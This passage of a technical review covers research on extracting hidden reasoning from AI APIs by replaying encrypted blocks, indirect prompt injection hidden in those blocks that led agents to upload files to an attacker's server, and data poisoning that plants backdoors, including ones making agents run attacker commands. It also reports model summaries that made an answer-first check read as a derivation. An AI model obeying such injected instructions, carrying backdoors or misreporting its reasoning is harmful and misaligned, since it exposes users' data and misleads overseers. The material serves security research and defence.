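Just Security proposes that the US first add the companies to the Entity List, then impose financial sanctions if they continue. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American technology, including chips, but doesn't stop it from using a reseller's account. The US put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, and Anthropic's figures for Zhipu date from about a year and a half later.

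## Secrets and abilities taken from models' hidden reasoning

Four of the five companies in Anthropic's September figures wanted Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic's API does not show in full. OpenAI and Google hide most of their models' reasoning too. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that anyone with an ordinary API account could read this hidden reasoning. All three providers sent it to customers in encrypted blocks. An attacker could pass a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same provider and get the weaker model to write out the text. The researchers also decoded blocks that strangers had published online, and found passwords and personal data in them.

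### Why customers hold reasoning they cannot read

A reasoning trace is richer training material than an answer, because a student model can learn every step of the solution. Traces can also contain things the provider doesn't want users to see. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 about cars that are easy to steal. Its answer only advised carmakers on better locks, but its hidden reasoning went through the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Developers train models to keep harmful material out of their answers but are wary of doing the same to the reasoning, because that could make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

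A model still needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Storing that reasoning would take up space on the provider's side and complicate the API, so the customer's program keeps it as an encrypted block and returns it with the next request. Customers cannot read the block because it is encrypted, and the encryption includes a tampering check that prevents them from editing it.

This check confirmed that the provider had made the block, but not which customer or conversation it came from. Providers do not publish the details of their encryption, but the experiments suggest that each used a single key for every block. The cryptographer Matthew Green had noticed part of the problem in May 2026. In Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green described a weekend project that "mostly doesn’t expose a particularly exciting vulnerability". It showed that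 customers could replay blocks out of order and in other conversations. Green reported this to the providers and says they did not accept that replay had any security implications.

Panfilov and colleagues found in July that blocks also worked in other people's accounts and, in most cases, with other models. Every Claude model they tested could use blocks from every other, except that Claude Fable 5's blocks worked only with Fable 5 itself. The GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from all the older OpenAI models in the test, and the Gemini models all accepted each other's. Sharing blocks between models is sensible because it lets customers switch to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation without losing the earlier reasoning.

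But the cheaper models are also less protected. Developers train their strongest models not to reveal their reasoning, and filter the output in case they reveal it anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 had weaker defences and would copy out the reasoning in a block from Opus 4.8 as though it were its own. Opus never received a suspicious request, so monitoring Opus would not have caught the attack. Copying 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720 at Haiku's prices. The attack took more effort and repeated attempts on OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had used this kind of replay against Claude.

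### How faithful the copies were

Nobody outside the providers has the original traces, so the researchers checked their extracted copies indirectly. Providers charge for hidden reasoning and therefore report how many tokens it used. The researchers gave each model 120 programming problems, extracted the reasoning, and compared the length of each copy with the reported token count. The lengths were close for most problems. The provider's own summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning.

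A matching length shows that the weaker model did not stop early or summarise, but the model can still replace a phrase or a number without changing the length. With Gemini, the researchers made up to 20 copies of a block, kept the three with the lowest error and merged them. If they measured error by length, as they did elsewhere, this selection partly explains a good match in length.

The contents of the copied reasoning are better evidence that it is accurate. In one public benchmark, agents run errands for an invented person called Alex Green, and the researchers recovered Green's name, street address and email from the reasoning of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A model inventing plausible reasoning would be unlikely to produce those details. The copies are therefore probably close to the originals, though any single sentence could be wrong.

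The decoded reasoning also casts doubt on the summaries that users see. The researchers compared it with 18 Opus 4.8 summaries of competition maths problems. In nine cases, the model had stated the answer before working it out. Eight of those summaries showed this. The ninth gave the answer first but changed "let me verify" to "let me set up coordinates", which made a check read like a derivation.

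### Passwords in published logs

Programmers and researchers often publish complete logs of an agent's work so that others can reproduce it. Careful people first delete any passwords from the visible text, but they cannot see what the encrypted blocks contain. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such logs from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Hugging Face, and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model then searched the decoded text for sensitive items, and a second pass removed placeholders and other false alarms.

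About 0.3% of the blocks contained something sensitive, but one session in 20 had at least one such block. The headline totals are 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens. Many came from benchmarks, which give the agent an invented person's details to work with. The paper's breakdown by category makes it possible to separate these out:

| Kind of item | All logs | Excluding benchmarks | Of these, found only in the reasoning |
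|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |

The credentials outside the benchmarks included 62 API keys and 33 passwords. The labelling model classified keys only by whether they looked genuine, regardless of any sign that the owner had cancelled them, so the number that still worked is probably lower.

The last column is smaller than the headline suggests. Most of the secrets were also in the visible part of the log, which anyone could read without breaking encryption. The researchers reply that the 62 keys would have stayed in the blocks even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly. They are right, and this matters most for careful users, who had reason to think their logs were safe. Companies' private logs probably hold more secrets than public ones, but a thief would have to get them first.

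A block can contain information that its owner never typed in that session. For example, an agent with memory may mention a note from an earlier conversation only in its reasoning. Deleting secrets can also create new copies of them. When a user asks an agent to clean up a project before publishing it, the agent rereads the material and lists in its hidden reasoning what it has to remove. In one published log, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex recalled the API keys it needed to delete, and the block preserved them.

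### Instructions inside a block

Someone who resumes a published log, perhaps to avoid repeating an expensive experiment, also feeds its reasoning blocks to their own agent. An attacker can use this to deliver an indirect prompt injection that neither the victim nor a filter can read. The attacker gives a model an instruction, saves the block in which the model reasons about following it, and inserts that block into a log. The provider would reject a block the attacker wrote directly, but this one passes the tampering check because one of the provider's own models wrote it.

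The researchers captured a reasoning block from OpenAI's o4-mini about backing up presentations to an outside server. They gave the block to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a thank-you slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the file to the attacker's server. In a second test, they hid a reasoning block produced by Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long research log. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the work, kept notes on its methods as the hidden instruction required, and uploaded them after every change.

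These demonstrations have no reported success rate. The attack is harder to deliver than the email in EchoLeak because the victim has to continue a stranger's session. It would also be harder to investigate because the instruction doesn't appear in the readable log.

### Tying a block to its conversation

The simplest fix is to include the customer's account number in the data that the tampering check covers. The provider could then reject any block that arrives from another account. This would protect the people who published logs, but a customer could still replay their own blocks in a different conversation.

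To prevent that, Panfilov and colleagues propose linking each block to its session and to the block before it:

τₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here τₙ in the inner bracket is the reasoning in block n, ‖ means joining pieces of text together, the salts are extra values mixed in, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The provider stores the fingerprint in the next block. If someone moves a block to another conversation, the fingerprint no longer matches. Customers have good reasons to branch conversations, shorten them and switch models, so the proposal checks that the surviving blocks are in the right order but does not require every block to be present.

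An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in order and then ask a weaker model to copy out its reasoning. Providers can make this harder by training weaker models to refuse such requests and by rejecting reasoning blocks from a different model, though rejecting them disrupts customers who switch models. They could also keep the reasoning on their own servers or delete it after each reply. But a model has to read its earlier reasoning in plain text to use it, and someone may find a way to make it repeat that text. The researchers conclude that encrypted reasoning can only ever be "semi-hidden".

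None of this makes the blocks already online safe. Providers would have to retire the old keys to do that, which would also stop customers from resuming old sessions. People who publish logs can protect themselves by deleting the blocks before publishing.

All three providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and by August 2026 the attacks no longer worked as described. The fixes did not cover every way of accessing the models at once. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report that the replay still worked on GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but no longer on Gemini. They told Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI before submitting the paper.

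### Whether a copier needs the full reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues used the decoded traces to look for signs of distillation. They placed the first 1% of an Opus 4.8 trace at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning and let Kimi, which is made by Moonshot, continue from there. On 29 of 30 problems, Kimi's visible answer then shared more wording with Opus's answer. On science and maths problems, the overlap score rose from 0.16 to 0.31. The same method hardly affected Inkling, the American model from Thinking Machines. One would expect this pattern if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's reasoning, but the researchers say the results cannot prove this. Training on Claude's visible answers might have a similar effect.

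Experiments in which researchers control the training can show more directly what a copier gains. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) reconstructed plausible reasoning from the answers and summaries that an API reveals. They took traces from an open model whose full reasoning anyone can read, and summarised them in the style of OpenAI's summaries. They then trained a second model to reconstruct a full trace from a question, an answer and a summary. They sent 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, for $173, and ran its answers and summaries through this second model. Finally, they trained a student model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the results.

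The table gives the student's scores in maths (MATH500), mixed science and maths (JEEBench) and coding (LiveCodeBench). R1 is DeepSeek's open reasoning model, and "small R1" is a much weaker version of it.

| What the student trained on | Maths | Science and maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
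| Small R1's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT traces reconstructed with small R1 | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT traces reconstructed with R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |

The paper emphasises that reconstructed traces did far better than raw answers and summaries, but training on those raw outputs made the student worse. Compared with the student before training, the best reconstruction added about five points in maths and 15 in science and maths, and nothing in coding. R1's own traces, which need no queries to OpenAI, did about as well overall. R1 is roughly as good as GPT-5.4 mini, so in this case there was little extra ability to steal.

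The rows with the small R1 are more worrying for providers. Training on that model's own reasoning lowered the student's maths score to 63.2%, but using it to reconstruct GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning helped raise the score to 73.2%. The extra ability must have come largely from OpenAI's model. A company copying a model better than any it can download would be in a similar position.

### Defences that alter the answers

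A provider could also change the visible output to make it less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences using 10,000 prompts, with one Qwen model as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. Three paraphrased the answers, three replaced 5% to 30% of them with wrong ones, two cut long answers short, and one removed the worked reasoning. The student scored 67.8% on a maths test without any defence and between 63.4% and 69.4% with eight of the nine, so those eight made little difference.

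Removing the reasoning cut the student's maths score to 31.4% but did not hurt its coding. The same defence reduced the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang takes as evidence that protection harms honest users. That may be too pessimistic, because a provider that lets its model finish its reasoning and then hides it should not lose correct answers. A fall this steep suggests that the removal step spoiled many of them. The student would then have been learning from bad answers as well as unexplained ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also covers only one pair of related models and an attacker who doesn't try to clean the data.

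Attackers who make even a small effort can change the result. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, retested a well-known defence called antidistillation sampling. Instead of choosing each token t by the model's own probability p(t), the defence picks from an altered distribution:

p̃(t) ∝ exp(log p(t)/τ + λΔ(t))

Here Δ(t) estimates how much learning from token t would harm a student, λ sets how strongly the defence favours harmful tokens, and τ is the usual setting for randomness. The original tests had looked promising, because a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% lowered the student's by about 40%.

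Those tests assumed that the attacker asked each question once and trained on the reply. Libon and colleagues used the same 5,231 school maths problems but first deleted the repeated nonsense that the defence tends to produce, which alone recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the three weakest settings they tested, an attacker who could also send twice as many queries, to retry wrong answers, recovered almost all of it. Some APIs let customers choose how a reply begins, and fixing the first word added about five percentage points more. Anthropic has removed that feature from its recent models.

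They conclude that a claim about such a defence means little unless it states how many queries the attacker can send, how many different questions the attacker has, and what the API allows. Honest customers also ask again when they get a bad answer, so a provider that degrades its answers cannot reasonably assume that attackers will ask only once.

### Training after the theft

A company that copies a model will probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that the combination beat either method alone. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B averaged 19.8% on three maths tests after distillation, 24.3% after reinforcement learning and 30.5% after both. They then retested antidistillation sampling with reinforcement learning added after distillation. The "low" and "mild" settings reduce the teacher's performance by about 10% and 30%.

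| Student and stage | No distillation | Distilled, no defence | Low defence | Mild defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before reinforcement learning | 24.3% | 38.0% | 34.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | 40.3% | 40.6% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 12.1% | 18.5% | 17.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 24.3% | 27.9% | 22.3% | 21.4% |

With the Qwen student, the defence appears to work until reinforcement learning closes the gap. But the student that never saw the teacher's answers also reached 40.3%, so by the end distillation gave almost no advantage for the defence to remove. With the Llama student, distillation still added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning, and the defence still worked. The students trained on altered answers finished below the one that had skipped distillation. The paper's title is therefore stronger than these results support. The defence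 is still impractical, because few providers would accept a 10% loss of performance to use it.

The paper's experiment on summaries is more convincing. The researchers took the answers and reasoning summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 give to any customer, and had a small open model expand them into full-length reasoning. For Claude and GPT, they also extracted the real reasoning traces by replaying the encrypted blocks. After reinforcement learning, a Llama student trained on the expanded summaries did about as well on the two harder maths tests as one trained on the real traces. When the small model wrote reasoning without seeing any summaries, the student gained nothing, so the useful information must have come from the commercial models.

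If that holds for larger models, stopping the replay of encrypted blocks protects people's passwords more than it protects a developer's lead. It may not hold, because the student models had at most 3 billion weights and the experiments covered only maths. The problems were also fairly easy for the teacher models. Claude's hidden traces had a median length of 175 tokens at the normal setting, so a summary may leave out very little. In a separate test with open models, a small advantage for full traces appeared after a second round of training. A summary would have far more to leave out if an agent reasoned for hours about a large program.

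Withholding the summaries as well might not help much. Zhang and colleagues also used R1 to reconstruct traces from GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone, and the student still scored 71.8% in maths and 41.6% in science and maths. Providers could make the answers less informative, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a company that wants to train on it. Javaheri and colleagues are more hopeful about recognising groups of related requests during a campaign, although this is difficult when the requests come from thousands of accounts.

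## Planting a backdoor with 250 training documents

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. It can affect every user, for instance by making the model favour one brand of printer. It can also plant a backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger appears in a prompt. A backdoored model can pass its developer's pre-release tests because the test prompts do not contain the trigger.

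In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that 250 training documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes their experiments, the largest on pretraining poisoning up to that time. The planted behaviour was harmless, and the researchers did not show that it would survive the training that turns a model into a product.

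### The earlier assumption

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 600 million to 7 billion weights. They tried four attacks: making the model write gibberish after a trigger, repeat its private instructions, comply with harmful requests, and prefer certain products or make false claims. All but the harmful-requests attack still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack persisted even when 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

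If an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning gets harder as models grow and train on more data. Poisoning 0.1% of a trillion tokens, for example, takes a billion tokens. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment could not show whether the percentage or the absolute amount of poisoned data mattered.

### Training 72 models

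Souly and colleagues separated the two by giving larger models more data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, following a common rule of about 20 training tokens per weight, so the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount, which made the smallest training set 6 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

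Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model trained on such documents should write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. Testing whether a model complies with harmful requests reveals little until post-training has taught it to refuse them.

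They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, a large enough increase that the text is visibly worse.

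### Why the number of documents matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set is easy to work out:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set, a share 22 times as large. The figures in the final column below are approximate because they come from charts that Anthropic published with the study.

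| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens, 600 million weights | Share of tokens, 13 billion weights | Rise in perplexity at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.00006% | No successful attack |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | 240 in the smallest model, 400 to 520 in the others |
| 500 | 0.007% | 0.0003% | 355 to 460 |

The clearest comparison is between two versions of the smallest model. The attack failed on the version trained on half the usual data, where 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens. It succeeded on the version trained on double the usual data, even though the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.0018%.

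The charts also suggest why 100 documents were too few. In most runs, the backdoor began to appear after the model had seen between 100 and 200 poisoned documents, whatever the total. The smallest model needed the most, and with 250 documents it ended with a weaker backdoor than the others. It is therefore fair to call the number of documents needed "near-constant", but 250 is not an exact threshold.

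Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data they are trained on. The clean data also probably does little to counteract the backdoor, because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger.

They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German. Another team's results fit it too. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They used about 40 training tokens per weight, which makes it possible to estimate the number of poisoned tokens:

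| Weights in the model | Share of tokens poisoned | Approximate poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, even though their shares of the training data differed by a factor of ten. These figures are for models straight after pretraining.

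### Poisoning a model during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers often get these examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could try to become one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

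They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to reach an attack success rate above 80%. They fitted a formula to the results, where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9ᵇ)

According to the formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But it predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiment needed, so the trend is more useful than the exact numbers. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

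### Getting text into the training data

Writing 250 documents is easy, but the attacker also has to get them into a developer's training set. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and argues that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. One long page may work less well than poisoned text spread across the training data. In the Pythia experiments, attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before its weights are updated.

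*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison datasets collected from the web. The first exploits image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Users download the images themselves, sometimes when the list is already years old. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

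The researchers bought several such domains, served only error messages from them, and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended in 60% of cases.

Buying a domain later does not alter a dataset that already contains a copy of each page. For these, the attacker has to change the page before the copy is made. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles twice a month. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, it went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach article i from the previous copy:

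tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is when the copying starts. The estimate was usually accurate to within about half an hour. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of the removals took more than an hour, and a bad edit that has been copied stays in the published copy even if someone removes it from Wikipedia minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Bans and limits on editing would lower this figure, but 250 documents is a tiny fraction of that many articles. The researchers did not edit any articles. They looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack on two image datasets, and found none.

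Graf and colleagues examined a third route, public comments on ordinary websites. They multiplied the chance that a page accepts comments, the chance that a comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the chance that the page then passes a developer's quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. A program could do this, but the estimate leaves out spam protection that the researchers could not see in the saved pages. They simulated the comments rather than posting them on real sites. The comparison with 250 documents also makes the attack look easier than it is, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

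### Whether the backdoor survives later training

The 250-document experiment stopped after pretraining, but Souly and colleagues tested whether later training would remove some of their other backdoors. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on 100 examples of answering German questions in English cut the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But this was an easy test, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples so well.

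Safety training does teach models not to comply with harmful requests, which may be why the compliance attack failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment while the gibberish attack survived. The gibberish attack clearly worked with as little as 0.001% of 100 billion tokens poisoned, or a million tokens. At a tenth of that, it had no clear effect. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts, so Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether the 250-document backdoor would survive safety training.

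Other results on whether backdoors survive later training are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on clean pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor planted in the previous stage. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens shifted preferences by 19 points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after instruction training. However, Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models, though the researchers had planted them after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor which makes agents act can survive clean post-training, but it rarely worked at the lowest poisoning rates.

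It is also uncertain how many documents an attacker would need to backdoor a larger model, because nobody has published a test. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, a model with 500 billion weights would need 10 trillion training tokens, 38 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. The number of documents needed barely changed over a 22-fold increase in training data, which is a good reason to expect that larger models would also require only a modest number. More complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code only in certain projects, may need more examples than gibberish does.

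### A theory of overall damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask a different question, namely how much poison harms a model's performance on ordinary text. They train a poisoned model and a matching clean one, then compare their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, the damage is:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

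In the experiments, Δ was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number and depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

This is surprising because a simple argument gives a = 2. A small amount of poison should move the weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model's weights are at the lowest point of the error curve, where it is flat, so a small move raises the error in proportion to the square of the distance. Halving the poison should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the error changes smoothly enough, so a fractional exponent needs another explanation.

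They propose that rare, extreme examples carry much of what a model can learn, and that training limits the influence of any one example to some cut-off τ. Raising the cut-off preserves more of what the rare clean examples teach, but also gives the poison more influence. Suppose the error from cutting off clean examples shrinks as τ^(−β), while the error from poison grows as ετ^γ. The two are equal when τ is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The damage depends on the square of these errors, which gives:

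a = 2β/(β + γ)

They then solve a simplified case exactly, using a form of linear regression in which values larger than t occur with probability t^(−q). The exponent is q/(q + 2) when there are few examples for each unknown weight, and 2 − 2/q when there are many. With q = 2, cutting the poison to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth when examples are few and to a hundredth when there are many. Applying this to language models requires further assumptions, which the researchers leave to future work.

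The theory neither supports nor limits the constant-number finding, because it concerns damage to ordinary text. Halder and colleagues state that they did not measure whether a backdoor works, and their experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. The damage can depend on the percentage of poisoned data even if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, since the trigger never appears in the clean text used to measure the damage. Souly and colleagues found that one backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight standard benchmarks they tried, so a developer who monitored only general performance would probably miss a backdoor like this.

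### Filtering and tracing the data

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. But if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents that reach it. A filter that removes 97% of 10,000 poisoned documents still leaves 300.

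Gibberish is relatively easy to filter because its perplexity is high. Zhang and colleagues expect fluent English that promotes a product or a false belief to pass most filters. Graf and colleagues' simulation supports this. Of the comments that survived text extraction, 5.5% of the poisoned ones passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the originals. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant, because the filters were rejecting web pages for poor quality rather than for containing poison. Some developers also use a model to rewrite training text. In a separate test, this removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

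Tracking where data came from works better against the attacks on expired domains and Wikipedia. A dataset's maintainers can publish a hash of each original image, so that anyone who downloads a different file can discard it. The maintainers of six datasets started doing this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Checking hashes stops the expired-domain attack, but it also rejects images that websites have only resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

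For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of them from a malicious edit timed to coincide with the copying. Holding the copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually remove. An attacker could still choose obscure articles or make changes that look legitimate. The open web has no trusted editors to make such corrections. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous comments and checking for text that has appeared since the last crawl, but they have not tested either idea.

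### Testing a finished model for triggers

A company that downloads someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner prompts the model to reproduce memorised fragments of its poisoned training text, looks for phrases that recur, and tests whether they change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

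The scanner depends on the model outputting some of the poisoned text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it. A backdoor may also have no fixed trigger phrase to find. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a scanner that reconstructs triggers flagged none of 18 models whose planted behaviour depended on the type of task, although fragments of the biased text appeared in all 18 models' output.

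*ToxScreen* (2026) ran a broader test on about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. It found that simple searches through individual tokens could recover triggers that more elaborate searches for a suspicious prompt missed.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another method, which examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model and looks for the token that stands out most. It identified part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models even when the attacker had left the layers it examines unchanged. When the attacker trained the model to evade the method, it failed in every case and the backdoor still worked perfectly. This evasion requires control over training, which the publisher of a downloadable model has but someone who only plants web pages does not.

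## A poisoned pretraining set that makes an agent run an attacker's command

A backdoor in an agent with a command line can do more damage than one that only produces gibberish, because the commands the agent writes run on its user's computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tested whether someone who can only add text to the pretraining data could make such an agent download and run the attacker's script. In the most successful version, the largest model wrote the attacker's command in about half its replies to requests that contained the trigger, even after three rounds of clean post-training. That took about 100 million tokens of poison. The attack never worked with 250 documents, the number that had been enough for gibberish.

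Earlier backdoors in agents required more access. In *Malice in Agentland* (2026), a small number of poisoned fine-tuning examples made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Both attacks rely on material that a developer chooses for post-training or downloads as a starting point. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often check post-training data by hand.

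### Two kinds of poison and two triggers

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. The first imitates a conversation in which the trigger appears and an agent responds with the attacker's command. The second is ordinary prose that states, as established fact, a false rule linking the trigger to the command, without any example of an agent following it.

They also compared two triggers. One is a rare string of characters that the attacker must later get into the agent's context, perhaps inside a log file or chat message. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the string contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

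The other trigger is any file path containing "anthropic". People who use Anthropic's software may already have such files on their computers, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after training. Victims set off the backdoor themselves when they mention one of these files, but the attacker can't control who does so or when.

### From web text to a command-line agent

The researchers trained models from scratch using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. They trained each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. The document counts they give for smaller amounts of poison imply about 200 tokens per document, so 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. They repeated each combination of model size, poison and trigger three times.

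They then turned every model into a command-line agent using only clean data. First they fine-tuned the models on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks. Next they trained them on about 9,400 pairs of answers to prefer the safer answer in each pair. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with answers that a program could check. The backdoor survived this realistic sequence of steps, but commercial developers do far more training at each step.

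The researchers tested the rare string by attaching it to 1,000 unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files. They tested the file paths with 995 requests for help setting up software or machines, using paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. They checked the text of each reply for the attacker's command but did not run the command. They then used a language model to assess a sample of these replies. It classified 98.5% of the commands triggered by file paths, and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string, as ones that would have worked if pasted into a command line.

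### Success in 32 tries and in one

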